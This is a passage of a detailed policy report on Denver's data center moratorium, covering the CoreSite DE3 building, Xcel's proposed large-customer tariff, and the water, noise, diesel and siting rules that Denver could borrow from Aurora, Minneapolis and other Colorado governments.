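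An ordinance set the deadline, so the council would presumably need another ordinance to change it. If an extension took as long to pass as the original bill, it would have to clear committee by the end of March 2027, before the working group's recommendations are due. The council could probably act faster, since five weeks passed between the original bill's first reading and its public hearing. Even so, members may have to vote on an extension before they know what the group will recommend.

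Larimer County, north of Denver, has already extended a similar pause twice. The pause began in January 2026 and was supposed to last 30 days. In February, the county's commissioners extended it to August 25. On July 13, they extended it again, to February 25, 2027, according to the county. They avoided a gap by acting six weeks before the deadline, but the pause will now last almost 13 months.

An extension of three to six months would cover the planned summer vote and might allow for some delay. It would also be easier to defend in court than another full year, especially if Denver had already published draft rules and could cite them as evidence that it was using the time to finish a specific task.

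Before May 21, the council could instead pass a short amendment that ends approval by right for data centers and requires a public hearing for each one. The working group and city staff would then have more time to work on the technical standards. Developers could apply in the meantime, but staff would no longer have to approve a data center just because it met the standards for a warehouse. The amendment would need to set clear criteria for the hearings, because without them the council would have little basis for refusing a project.

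Denver is due to elect its mayor and all its council members in April 2027, and their new terms begin in July. The current council would decide whether to extend the moratorium, but a summer vote on the rules could fall to the next one. In that case, the officials who promised in August to take the group's work seriously may not be the ones who vote on it, and Kashmann will have left because he has reached the city's limit of three terms.

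### The outcomes Johnston has left open

Johnston told Denver7 in August that the end of the moratorium did not guarantee that data centers could return to Denver. He said the city could extend the pause, "dramatically restrict" construction or allow no more data centers.

Earlier in the year, he had said, "We think we need to build more data centers," according to News From The States. The August list did not mention building more. But in the city's announcement the same month, he predicted a "gold standard" agreement for regulating data centers, which suggests he still expected Denver to have some. His list is better evidence that he did not want to decide before the working group had met than that he had come to favor a ban.

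The council could extend the pause or ban new data centers with a fairly short ordinance. Allowing them under strict conditions, the outcome closest to Johnston's original position, would take the longest to prepare because the council would need detailed standards that staff could apply to each project. That outcome is also the most likely to need an extension of the pause.

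## Rules under study: electricity use and who pays for it

The working group's energy topics are energy use, cooling systems and renewable energy. It can recommend ways to make data centers waste less power, but the PUC decides who pays for the power plants and lines that supply them.

### How much electricity CoreSite DE3 could use

If DE3's computers ran at their full 18 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would use 157,680 megawatt-hours (MWh). The 53 Walmart stores and related facilities that Xcel supplies in Colorado together use about 150,000 MWh a year, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026).

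The table uses the ratio of 750 homes per megawatt from Vilonen and colleagues.

| | Average power | Electricity per year | Equivalent homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE3, computers only, full load | 18 MW | 157,680 MWh | 13,500 |
| DE3, whole building, full load | 20 to 23 MW | 175,200 to 201,480 MWh | 15,000 to 17,250 |
| DE3, whole building, half load | 10 to 11.5 MW | 87,600 to 100,740 MWh | 7,500 to 8,600 |
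| All three CoreSite buildings, full load | 65 to 75 MW | 569,400 to 657,000 MWh | 49,000 to 56,000 |

That ratio is based on a home using nearly 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year. Colorado homes use roughly 8,400 in recent federal figures, so the same amount of electricity would supply about 40 percent more homes there.

Every row except the first includes cooling and electrical losses. CoreSite's figures imply a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total power divided by computing power) of 1.1 to 1.25, which means every MWh for the computers requires another 0.1 to 0.25 MWh for everything else.

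The half-load row is probably closest to what DE3 will use, since CoreSite says its data centers average about half of their design capacity. A colocation building fills up as customers rent space, and those customers rarely run every server at its limit. However, PUE is usually worse in a half-empty building because pumps, fans and transformers still use power at low load.

A limit on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by its computers' use, would reward efficient cooling but would not limit total consumption. A campus three times as large can have the same PUE. Replacing old servers with efficient ones can even raise PUE while saving electricity, because the computers' use may fall proportionally more than the building's overhead.

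### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million MWh, so customers pay $100 per MWh toward those costs. A data center then buys another 1 million MWh.

- If serving it adds $50 million a year in costs, the average falls to about $95.
- If serving it adds $150 million, the average rises to about $105.
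- If the utility spends the $150 million and the data center never opens, the average rises to $115.

The first outcome is more likely when a utility has spare plants and lines, and Xcel has few. After decades of nearly flat demand, it needs so much new supply that the PUC approved about 6,000 MW of new generation in November 2025. Xcel also has a financial reason to build, because investor-owned utilities earn a return on their investments. *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company plans to invest $60 billion across its business from 2026 to 2030, and that executives see another $10 billion in possible projects, including plants and lines for data centers.

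The clearest evidence that data centers raise electricity costs comes from PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its independent market monitor concluded that data centers were the main reason for high prices in the market where PJM pays power plants to be available. Colorado has no such market, and the PUC sets Xcel's rates, so any increase would come through rate cases.

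Colorado's average residential electricity rates rose 36.4 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 31.5 percent nationally, according to Xcel figures reported in Kiowa County Press' *Colorado utilities commission approves electric rate increase*. The PUC approved another increase in September 2026. A settlement proposed in June would have added $6.13 a month to the average household bill, bringing it to $110.81, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Data centers are unlikely to explain most of the rise since 2019, because Colorado has only one hyperscale center. But after these increases, households have good reason to worry about paying for power lines built for data centers. *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) reports that it is difficult to determine how much residential customers pay for data centers or benefit from them.

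### Xcel's proposed rates for large customers

In its November 2025 decision, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) accepted that data centers without firm commitments could significantly raise rates and emissions. It therefore barred Xcel from including large customers in its demand forecasts until they signed contracts, according to the PUC's *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025). Xcel wanted the protections to start at 100 MW, but the PUC chose 50 MW.

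On April 2, 2026, Xcel proposed a separate tariff, or set of rates and terms, for new customers that need at least 50 MW. Xcel's position is that these customers would pay their own way. One of its witnesses told the PUC that the proposal would charge them "at least the full incremental cost" of their service. The main terms are:

- a contract of at least 15 years, including up to five years for the customer to build up its demand
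- a minimum monthly bill based on 80 percent of the power the customer reserves, even if it uses less
- an exit fee equal to the minimum bills for the rest of the contract
- two years' notice and a payment if the customer wants to reserve less power.

Such terms are becoming common. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a sharp rise in tariffs for large customers since early 2025 (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). In May, Minnesota regulators approved an Xcel tariff that also has a 15-year minimum. They required Xcel to create a separate rate class for data centers, which should make the cost of serving them easier to identify in later rate cases, according to Fresh Energy's *Regulatory statement* (2026).

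The Colorado PUC suspended Xcel's proposal so it could hold hearings. Denver asked to join the case on May 15, three days before the moratorium vote. The city was concerned that costs could shift to existing customers and that rapid growth in demand could affect its climate policies. Google, Walmart and the Data Center Coalition also joined.

Xcel wanted only the PUC, its staff and the state's consumer advocate to see individual customers' forecasts and locations. The PUC ruled that other parties could also see them if they signed confidentiality agreements and did not compete with Xcel's customers. Denver's experts should therefore be able to check some of Xcel's assumptions, though they could not share the confidential details with the working group. Location matters because transmission into the Denver area is already constrained, so a data center there may require different grid upgrades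 from one elsewhere.

The PUC wanted the evidentiary hearing to finish by October 28.

### The evidence against Xcel's claim

The Southwest Energy Efficiency Project and Rewiring America, two nonprofits that promote energy efficiency and home electrification, support a separate tariff but say Xcel's version leaves other customers at financial risk. In *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman*, Fieldman (2026) argues on their behalf that a customer could reserve a large amount of power, prompt Xcel to build for it and then cut its reservation.

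Xcel's formula largely prevents such a customer from lowering the total it owes by cutting its reservation, although Fieldman says the total would shrink with each cut. Suppose a data center has reserved 100 MW, with ten years left on its contract. Its minimum bill covers 80 MW. If it cuts its reservation to 60 MW, the minimum falls to 48 MW, but it must also pay for the other 32 MW for the rest of the ten years. It therefore still pays for 80 MW, assuming rates stay the same.

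Her stronger objection is that this payment depends on Xcel's rates, not on the cost of the equipment Xcel built for the customer. In one of Xcel's scenarios, 2,000 MW of new demand would require grid reinforcements costing about $124 million a year but would bring in about $95 million in standard transmission revenue. Other customers could be left to cover the remaining $29 million even if no data center left early or cut its reservation.

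The shortfall is for transmission only, so it does not prove that large customers would underpay for their service overall. The scenario also involves about 30 times the demand of CoreSite's full campus. In a growing region, other customers might eventually use any capacity that a data center gave up. But transmission lines can last for decades after a 15-year contract ends, and Fieldman says Xcel has not shown that its reduction payment would cover the remaining cost. She wants the PUC to base the payment on that cost and bar Xcel from passing any shortfall to households or small businesses.

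Xcel's terms would protect other customers much better than an ordinary rate with no minimum commitment, but they do not yet guarantee that data centers will pay the full cost of serving them.

### Why the tariff may miss CoreSite

The proposed tariff might not apply to CoreSite's campus. It covers only customers that apply for new or expanded service after it takes effect, and an existing customer has to add at least 50 MW to be covered. DE3 is well below 50 MW. At DE3's ratio of total power to computing power, DE4 and DE5 would together add about 46 to 53 MW, so a small design change could determine whether the tariff applied. CoreSite might also add the buildings in separate years.

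Colorado's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter* says new customers using 20 to 50 MW "may also be subject" to the tariff, but the testimony describing Xcel's filing doesn't mention such a group.

*Answer Testimony of Alexander Squires Lopez* (2026) proposes lowering the threshold to 20 MW and counting all of a customer's demand, including what it used before the tariff began. CoreSite's full campus would then almost certainly qualify once it expanded. Squires Lopez notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, proposed a 20 MW threshold in April for registering large computing sites. But that proposal concerns reliability, not rates, and the PUC has already chosen 50 MW for a closely related purpose, so he may struggle to persuade it to go lower.

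The tariff's 50 MW minimum matters in Denver because city sites tend to be small. A new building as large as the city's biggest dedicated data center, equipped like DE3, would need only about half that much. Even a strong tariff could therefore leave most new data centers in Denver on ordinary business rates.

### Which rules Denver could adopt

The working group will need to separate rules the city can enforce from those it can only ask the state to adopt.

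| Possible rule | Who could impose it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency standards for new data centers, such as a maximum PUE | Denver, through its building and energy codes |
| Annual reports on electricity use, peak demand and PUE | Denver |
| A plan for power supply before site approval | Denver, as a condition of approval |
| Minimum bills, exit fees and contract length | PUC |
| Payment for new lines and power plants | PUC |
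| Lower bills for cutting use at peak times | PUC |
| Renewable power for every hour of use | The state, with Denver's authority uncertain |

Reporting would be the easiest place to start. Vilonen and colleagues say that poor reporting is one reason the industry's environmental effects are so uncertain. Denver could easily check CoreSite's estimate that its buildings run at half of capacity with a year of meter readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) goes further and calls for independent monitoring. Denver could probably get a building's total electricity use from Xcel's meters and ask the operator for the computers' share. It should require both, because an operator could report an excellent PUE without revealing that its total use had doubled.

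An efficiency standard would need more careful design. If Denver checked PUE only in the building plans, a data center could perform much worse in use. If the city measured PUE in the first year of operation, a colocation center might fail simply because few customers had moved in. An annual limit that tightened as the building filled would avoid both problems, but the city would have to decide how to measure occupancy.

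Before approving a site, the city could also require the applicant to show how it would get its power, including any new substation. Residents would then learn about the upgrades earlier. But if Denver tried to dictate who paid for them, it would be regulating rates, which is the PUC's job.

A utility has to build enough capacity for the hours of highest demand, so a data center that uses less power during those hours is cheaper to serve and could reduce the need for upgrades. Fieldman wants the PUC to lower the minimum bill for data centers that prove they can do this. In *Docket Nos. ER26-191-000 & ER26-191-001*, a case about Xcel's Colorado transmission service, Federal Energy Regulatory Commission members Rosner and Chang (2026) urged the utility to consider whether its tariff lets large customers operate flexibly or pair their demand with new generation.

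A company that runs its own servers can delay some computing for a few hours. CoreSite would find that harder because its customers control the machines. It could offer them cheaper contracts if they agree to delay some of their computing, or use batteries to cover part of the building's electricity demand.

### Renewable power by the year and by the hour

Denver could ask data centers to match their electricity use with renewable power. The failed state bill SB26-102 would have required annual matching and had the PUC study hourly matching. The difference is large for a building that runs all night, because annual matching lets solar power generated during the day offset electricity used after dark.

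Suppose a data center uses a constant 20 MW, or 480 MWh a day, and pays for a solar farm that produces 480 MWh a day. If the farm produces all its power in ten daylight hours, the data center can use only 200 MWh of it directly. The other 280 MWh goes to the grid, and the data center draws the same amount from other power plants after dark. Its electricity use is 100 percent matched by renewable power when totaled over a year, but only about 42 percent matched when counted hour by hour.

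Annual matching can still reduce emissions by helping to finance a new solar farm, whose surplus may replace power from coal or gas plants. It reduces them much less if the operator buys certificates from a farm that would have been built anyway. Squires Lopez would therefore count only resources beyond those the utility already plans to build.

To match its electricity use in every hour with solar power alone, the operator in this example would need to store at least 280 MWh every day, plus enough to cover losses and cloudy weather. That would reduce its dependence on gas and coal plants but cost more. A high target short of 100 percent might avoid the most expensive hours.

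Xcel's proposal includes an optional Clean Transition Tariff, under which large customers could pay for new carbon-free power. It would accept technologies such as geothermal, nuclear and long-duration storage but exclude ordinary wind, solar and short-duration batteries. Squires Lopez notes that it would still accept hydroelectric power, which is not a new technology. He also cites Xcel's deal with Google in Minnesota, which included 1,400 MW of wind and 200 MW of solar. Xcel's restrictions could help fund power that is available at night, but they would exclude the cheapest ways for a data center to start matching its electricity use with carbon-free power.

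Denver on its own would have trouble imposing hourly matching, because data centers in the city generally have to buy their electricity from Xcel and cannot switch to a supplier with more power at night. The city would have a better chance with an annual requirement and hourly reporting, which would show the hourly gap without requiring operators to close it immediately.

### What this means for Denver's climate targets

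Denver aims to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. Vilonen and colleagues report that electricity for U.S. data centers caused 61 million metric tons of emissions in 2023, which works out to about 0.35 tons per MWh. At that rate, DE3 would cause roughly 31,000 to 35,000 tons a year at half load. The actual figure will depend on Xcel's mix of power plants.

That mix may improve more slowly than Denver had expected. In March, Xcel suggested delaying the retirement of two coal units at Hayden, in northwest Colorado, from 2027 and 2028 to 2030 (Best, 2026, *Can data center developers help Xcel Energy drive down emissions?*). In June, it asked to keep another coal unit running until March 2028 to help meet demand (Kiowa County Press, 2026, *Colorado Public Utilities Commission announces September public comment and engagement opportunities*). DE3 did not cause these shortages, which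 also reflect a long breakdown at Xcel's largest coal unit. But a data center that opens while Xcel is short of power makes it harder to close old plants on time.

Efficiency rules would reduce the emissions of each new data center, though the city's total emissions could still rise with each one Denver allows. A renewable energy requirement could offset more of that increase, especially if it funded new supply that generates power at about the times data centers need it. A ban would keep the emissions out of Denver's total, but the same servers might run on a dirtier grid elsewhere.

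## Rules under study: water, noise, air pollution and siting

Denver has more control over a data center's water use, noise, exhaust and location than over the price of its electricity. It can also borrow from two cities that worked on similar rules in 2026. Aurora, Illinois, adopted its rules in March. The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance on November 12, but the mayor vetoed it.

Aurora started from almost the same position as Denver. Its code classed data centers as warehouses, and it paused new ones for 180 days while a task force of city officials wrote replacement rules, according to the City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations*. The most detailed text of those rules is a staff draft that the City of Aurora (2026) presented on March 18, six days before the council voted. News reports confirm that the council kept the draft's main limits on water and location,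 but it may have changed some other figures.

### Why saving water can cost electricity

Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat. A cooling tower needs roughly 2 liters in all, because minerals build up as the water evaporates and some of it has to be drained regularly.

Air cooling avoids this loss. Fans blow outdoor air across coils that carry the building's heat, but the coils can't get colder than that air, so on hot days compressors have to do the rest of the cooling. Evaporation can cool water below the air temperature, often by 30°F or more on a dry Denver afternoon, which leaves less work for the compressors. Denver's altitude also makes air cooling less effective, because thin air carries less heat and the fans must move more air.

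The term "closed-loop cooling" can mislead because it describes only the pipes between the servers and the outdoor equipment. The loop must still release its heat outside, either through dry coils or through a cooling tower that evaporates water. A rule that limited water use would therefore be safer than one that only required a closed loop.

If air cooling raised CoreSite DE3's power usage effectiveness by 0.2, the building would need another 3.6 MW at full load, enough for about 2,700 homes by the legislative staff's ratio. The extra demand would be highest on hot afternoons, when the grid is already under strain.

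Power plants use water too. Vilonen and colleagues report that U.S. data centers consumed 66 billion liters directly in 2023 and nearly 800 billion liters through the electricity they bought. (Their memorandum converts the direct figure to more than 500,000 acre-feet, which is about ten times too high.) The indirect figure is about 4.5 liters per kWh. At that rate, generating the extra electricity in the example would consume 0.9 liters for each kWh of computing, while DE3 would save about 2 liters on site. Air cooling would still save water overall, though less than the building's meter would show. The net saving in Colorado is probably larger than this estimate, because the national average includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

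### How much water an 18 MW data center uses

Water use efficiency, also called water usage effectiveness (WUE), is the number of liters of water a data center uses per kWh of computing. At full load, DE3 would use 230,000 gallons (about 870,000 liters) of water a day, and its computers would use 432,000 kWh. That gives a WUE of about 2.0.

Denver Water told Cole in April that it did not know what share of DE3's water would evaporate. CoreSite's estimate of 75 percent looks right, since evaporation requires 1.5 liters out of 2.0.

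The table compares DE3 with an otherwise identical building that met Aurora's WUE limit of 0.2. The last column uses a figure from Gigafact's *Could a new Denver data center use up to 800,000 gallons* (2026), which puts total use by Denver Water's customers at 180 million gallons, evidently per day.

| | Gallons a day | Gallons a year | Share of Denver Water's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE3, full load | 230,000 | 84 million | 0.13% |
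| DE3, expected average | 115,000 | 42 million | 0.06% |
| 18 MW at a WUE of 0.2, full load | 22,800 | 8.3 million | 0.01% |
| All three CoreSite buildings, full load | 805,000 | 294 million | 0.45% |

The full-load totals are upper limits because cooling towers evaporate less water in cold weather. A single-family home uses about 200 gallons a day, so DE3 at full load would use as much water as 1,150 homes. Oldham's comparison with 4,600 residential customers appears to be based on people rather than homes, and on indoor use only.

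Will Toor, director of the Colorado Energy Office, argues that water is a much smaller problem than electricity. He told The Denver Gazette's *Tapped* series that in a decade, data centers might use about 6,000 acre-feet of water a year for cooling, or 0.1 percent of what Colorado consumes. They could use up to 20 percent of the state's electricity. But the Federation of American Scientists estimates in *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* that five proposed or unfinished hyperscale centers could use as much water as all the households in Fort Collins and Grand Junction combined. Both estimates could be roughly right, because farms use most of Colorado's water and households use little of it.

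A statewide percentage is of little use to Denver, which must supply treated water through its own pipes. Toor himself said a badly chosen site could harm local supplies. Still, DE3's share of Denver Water's total is small, and the case for a limit rests more on avoiding waste and on what several larger centers might use.

### Denver Water's policy and the 2026 drought

Denver Water applied a single standard to CoreSite's DE3 building, which met it, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site. The utility does not limit evaporation or prohibit evaporative cooling. Spokesperson Todd Hartman said CoreSite could have paid to extend the recycled water supply to the site but chose not to. With that connection, DE3 would not have needed drinking water for cooling.

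Hartman also said DE3 would use far more water than other data centers in the service area, which use roughly 10,000 gallons a day. If each of Denver's 50 or so data centers uses that much, DE3 at full load would increase their combined use by nearly half. Most of those data centers are small operations in shared buildings, so the comparison is a poor measure of DE3's efficiency.

The council passed the moratorium during a drought. On May 11, Denver Water's reservoirs were 79 percent full, below the average of 85 percent, Cole reported. The utility had begun draining Antero Reservoir for the first time since 2002, moving the water to another reservoir to reduce evaporation. It expected to save enough water to supply 15,000 to 20,000 households for a year. In August, Mayor Mike Johnston mentioned the drought when he told Denver7 why residents worried about data centers' water use.

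Denver could set a maximum WUE in its building code, alongside a limit on power usage effectiveness. Aurora's draft combined a WUE of 0.2 with a power usage effectiveness of 1.2. Liquid cooling that sprays water only in hot weather does well on both measures. However, colocation companies would find it harder to use than companies that own their servers, because colocation customers choose the servers and many ordinary servers have no connection for liquid.

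The city would also have to decide whether to count recycled water when calculating water usage effectiveness (WUE). Aurora's summary says evaporative cooling is prohibited, but the draft banned only evaporative chillers that use drinking water and left recycled water out of the WUE calculation. The draft's approach would suit Denver better because a developer near a recycled water line could save both drinking water and electricity, although other users, such as parks, might want the same supply.

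Tucson, another dry city, has proposed similar rules. Projects that average at least 7.48 million gallons of water a month would need the mayor and council to approve a water application and a conservation plan, according to the City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026). Smaller data centers could not use drinking water for cooling. DE3 would use about 7 million gallons a month at full load, just below the threshold, so under Tucson's rules it would have needed another source of cooling water.

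The city would not learn how much water a finished building uses from either WUE or a ban on drinking water, but Denver Water already has the meters to measure it. Hartman called reporting "a positive step" when he explained why the utility had taken no position on the failed state bill, so the utility seems unlikely to offer much resistance to a city reporting rule.

### Noise and the limits of an ordinary decibel test

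Most of a data center's constant noise comes from the fans, pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat day and night. Transformers add a low hum. Diesel generators are much louder but run only occasionally.

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Two identical machines are 3 dB louder than one, and 14 identical generators would be about 11.5 dB louder. Outdoors, the sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A generator would be about 22 dB quieter at 1,000 feet than at 75 feet, the distance one critic gives between DE3 and the unfinished senior home.

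Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, written dBA, which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, the reduction is 26 dB, so a 70 dB hum counts as only 44 dBA. Denver's noise ordinance generally limits the sound that reaches a home to 55 dBA by day and 50 dBA at night, so this hum would be legal at any hour. Low-pitched sound also passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, and a constant hum can be more annoying than its decibel reading suggests.

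The health evidence is limited but supports some concern. Vilonen and colleagues cite a study of northern Virginia in which neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers were 5.7 dB louder in the afternoon than neighborhoods two miles away, or almost four times the sound energy. The reported levels, 28.0 and 22.3 dB, are strangely low for a suburban afternoon, so the difference is more useful than either number. The researchers found no danger to hearing but thought the low hum might affect well-being. Another study the memorandum cites links long exposure to sound below 200 hertz with poorer logical reasoning and calculation.

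Aurora's draft set limits of 59 dBA by day and 49 dBA at night, measured at the data center's property line. Adopting those limits in Denver would change little for homes next to a data center, because Denver's night limit is almost the same and its day limit is already lower. Aurora's testing requirements would make more difference. An applicant has to measure existing noise for a week and pay an independent engineer to model the new building's noise. Alison Lindburg, Aurora's sustainability director, said the city checks the result once the building is running, before it issues the permit to operate (IPM Newsroom, *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches*). Operators must also test their noise every year.

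Denver could add a separate limit for low frequencies, or use C-weighted decibels, which count a 63-hertz hum almost in full. It could also limit how much a data center may raise noise above the existing background level. That would protect quiet streets more than streets near highways. In Elyria-Swansea, which is already loud, a fixed limit might do more good.

### Diesel exhaust and generator tests

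Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can enter the lungs and bloodstream. Long power outages are rare, so neighbors of most data centers are likely to breathe more exhaust from generator tests than from emergency use.

CoreSite's permit allows each of DE3's 14 engines to run for 25 non-emergency hours a year. If CoreSite used all of those hours and ran the engines in pairs, neighbors would be exposed to noise and exhaust from the tests for 175 hours a year. At 10 hours per engine, which CoreSite says some of its other sites average, the total would be 70 hours. Running fewer engines together reduces the noise and the concentration of exhaust, but it spreads the tests over more days.

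A cleaner engine emits less pollution in every hour of use. For generators of this size, the federal Tier 2 standard allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons combined per kWh. Tier 4 allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides and lowers the limit on particles from 0.20 grams to 0.03. If all 14 engines ran at full power for 25 hours, they could emit about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides under Tier 2 and about 1 ton under Tier 4.

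The gain from Tier 4 engines would be smaller in short tests because the catalyst they usually rely on to remove nitrogen oxides works poorly until it is hot. Batteries would avoid this problem, but a battery that could run DE3 through a two-day outage would be enormous. A more practical design might use batteries for short outages and a few clean generators for long ones.

Vilonen and colleagues summarize evidence that diesel pollutants increase respiratory and heart disease, early deaths and some cancers. They also cite a model in which U.S. data centers could cause about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 early deaths. By 2028, the annual public health cost could exceed $20 billion, and households in disadvantaged communities could bear up to 200 times the burden of households in less affected places. These national estimates include pollution from power plants, so they cannot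 be used to calculate the harm from DE3's generators. The memorandum calls for more research on the long-term health of people who live near data centers.

Colorado's air pollution law lets cities adopt their own rules if they are at least as strict as the state's, so Denver does not have to rely on state permits alone. In August, Chicago ordered its chief sustainability officer to publish rules for data center air permits within 90 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Denver could write similar rules or require Tier 4 engines as a condition of zoning approval, as Aurora's draft did.

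The city could also ban tests on days when the state issues an ozone alert. This would be a small burden on operators, since they can choose when to test. Another useful rule would forbid data centers from running backup generators outside emergencies under a financial arrangement with another company. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 2025 to allow this for up to 50 hours a year. DE3's permit already forbids it, but the next developer's might not.

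### Where data centers should go

Councilmember Darrell Watson told Denver7 in August that data centers could go into industrial areas across Denver, "which are predominantly communities of color". The most obvious zoning rule would limit data centers to industrial land, where planners usually put noisy buildings with large engines, but in Denver that would direct them to neighborhoods that already have the most pollution, such as Elyria-Swansea.

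A setback, or minimum distance from homes, can correct some of this. Aurora allows data centers only in manufacturing, office, research and light-industrial districts. It requires ground-level chillers and generators to be at least 1,000 feet from homes, hospitals and schools, and rooftop chillers to be at least 1,500 feet away. It also bans rooftop generators, as The Real Deal's *Aurora passes stringent rules on data center developments* (2026) reported.

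These distances rule out a lot of land. A 1,000-foot radius around a single house excludes about 72 acres. Aurora's zoning administrator, John Curley, said few sites would be left unless developers tore down existing buildings, according to the Daily Herald. One council member proposed half a mile, which would have excluded about 500 acres around each house, but her amendment failed.

Denver is so built up that a 1,000-foot setback could come close to a ban on large new data centers. Most of the remaining sites would probably be on the big industrial tracts toward the airport. That part of the city includes Montbello, where most residents are Black or Latino, so a setback would not fully answer Watson's objection, but it would keep the engines much farther from homes than DE3's are.

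Minneapolis's ordinance would have allowed new data centers only in existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Supporters wanted to fill empty offices and shore up property tax revenue. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer argued that when downtown property values fall, homeowners and renters pay more of the city's taxes.

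This approach has some appeal for Denver, which already has many data centers downtown that draw few complaints. It would also move the burden away from industrial neighborhoods. But a large center needs space for its chillers and generators, and downtown has apartments too. In Minneapolis, after residents protested, a developer dropped a plan to buy a former newspaper printing plant beside apartment buildings.

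The ordinance also capped server space at 150,000 square feet. City staff had proposed 175,000 and the planning commission 50,000, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026). Floor area is a rough measure of a data center's effects, so Denver would do better to set a limit in megawatts. At DE3's density, 150,000 square feet would hold about 28 MW of computers, but racks of AI chips can use several times as much power in the same space.

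The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* explains that state law prevents cities from writing their own rules for building equipment, so Minneapolis had reason to regulate data centers by size and location. Denver can use its own building and energy codes, so it could allow a larger building that runs quietly and uses little water.

### What the two sets of rules would have meant for DE3

The entries marked "draft" come from Aurora's staff draft.

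| | Aurora, Illinois | Minneapolis (vetoed) | CoreSite DE3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Public hearing and council vote | Council vote on each project | City staff, no hearing |
| Location | Industrial, office and research districts | Existing buildings in two downtown districts | New building in an industrial district |
| Distance from homes | 1,000 to 1,500 ft for equipment | None reported | Apartments across the street |
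| Server space | No limit reported | 150,000 sq ft | 97,000 sq ft |
| Other uses in the building | Not required | Required | None |
| WUE | 0.2 | None reported | About 2.0 |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.2 (draft) | None reported | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Generators | Tier 4 (draft) | None reported | Tier 2 |
| Renewable energy | On-site power or batteries, with alternatives | Green power program above 50,000 sq ft | No local requirement |

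Aurora's draft setback would have stopped DE3 at its present site because of the apartments across the street. The senior home might not have counted, since the draft protected only homes, hospitals and schools that existed when the council approved a data center, and CoreSite says its permit came first. On another site, CoreSite would have needed a different cooling system and cleaner generators to meet the rules.

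The Minneapolis rules would also have stopped DE3, because it is a new building outside downtown with no other use. It would have met the 150,000-square-foot cap but would have been too large under the planning commission's version.

A hearing and a council vote alone would have given residents a chance to stop the project, but no guarantee. The council was already uneasy about DE3 in 2024, when it refused to advance the tax break, but members might still have approved the building with conditions that staff had no power to demand, such as recycled water or Tier 4 engines.

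Neither city's rules offer much support for forcing changes on DE3 now. Aurora exempted its four existing data centers and five more in development from the new standards, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers*. But it requires existing centers to report their energy and water use, test their noise every year and test no more than two generators at once.

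### The dispute over council approval

The Minneapolis ordinance failed over a late amendment that required the council to approve each data center. It passed 7 to 6. Council member Aurin Chowdhury said a vote on each project would let the council keep up with changes in the industry and consider each center's purpose, including AI surveillance. Mayor Jacob Frey wrote in his veto letter that the requirement would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and a "de facto ban", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026).

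Frey's objection is reasonable if the council can refuse a project for any reason. A developer would have to buy or option a site, pay for designs and then wait for a political vote it could not predict. Aurora also requires a vote on each project, but its council has written limits on noise, water and distance to guide the decision. In Denver, a refusal based on such limits would also be easier to defend in court than one based on the customers a data center might serve, since zoning normally deals with a building's effects on its surroundings.

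The amendment led Frey to veto the ordinance. He had said he would sign the framework that city staff originally proposed, which included the downtown restriction and a size cap. The council failed to override the veto on November 20, and the moratorium expired the next day, leaving Minneapolis without new rules to replace it. The city's planning commission will hold a hearing on another ordinance on December 14, and the council expects to vote on December 17.

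## June to December 2026: other Colorado governments and the 2027 legislature

Minneapolis let its pause expire without new rules, and several Colorado governments could do the same in 2027. Logan, Larimer and Jefferson counties had paused data centers before Denver did, though Denver was the first of Colorado's three largest cities to do so. On May 19, the day after Denver's vote, commissioners in Jefferson County, west of the city, extended their pause to March 2027, Wilson reported. Like Denver, the county had no clear definition of a data center in its zoning rules, and the closest one was almost 50 years old.

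The table lists the main local measures. Some end dates are estimates based on the reported length of the pause.

| Government | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan County | Pause, then permanent rules | October 21, 2025 | By February 17, 2026 |
| Larimer County | Pause, extended twice | January 27, 2026 | February 25, 2027 |
| Jefferson County | Pause, extended | Before May 19, 2026 | March 2027 |
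| Denver | One-year pause | May 21, 2026 | May 21, 2027 |
| Boulder County | Six-month pause | Early June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| Longmont | Cap on electricity use | June 2026 | None reported |
| Broomfield | 18-month pause, 10 MW or more | July 2026 | About January 2028 |
| Woodland Park | 18-month pause | July 2026 | About January 2028 |
| Monument | Six-month pause | Summer 2026 | Winter 2026–27 |
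| Lochbuie | Five-year pause | July 2026 | July 2031 |
| Aurora | Pause | November 23, 2026 | September 2027 |

Boulder County's six-month pause was due to expire at the start of December, and it is unclear whether the commissioners have extended it. Larimer County's pause applies only to land outside city limits, so towns in the county make their own decisions (Larimer County, 2026).

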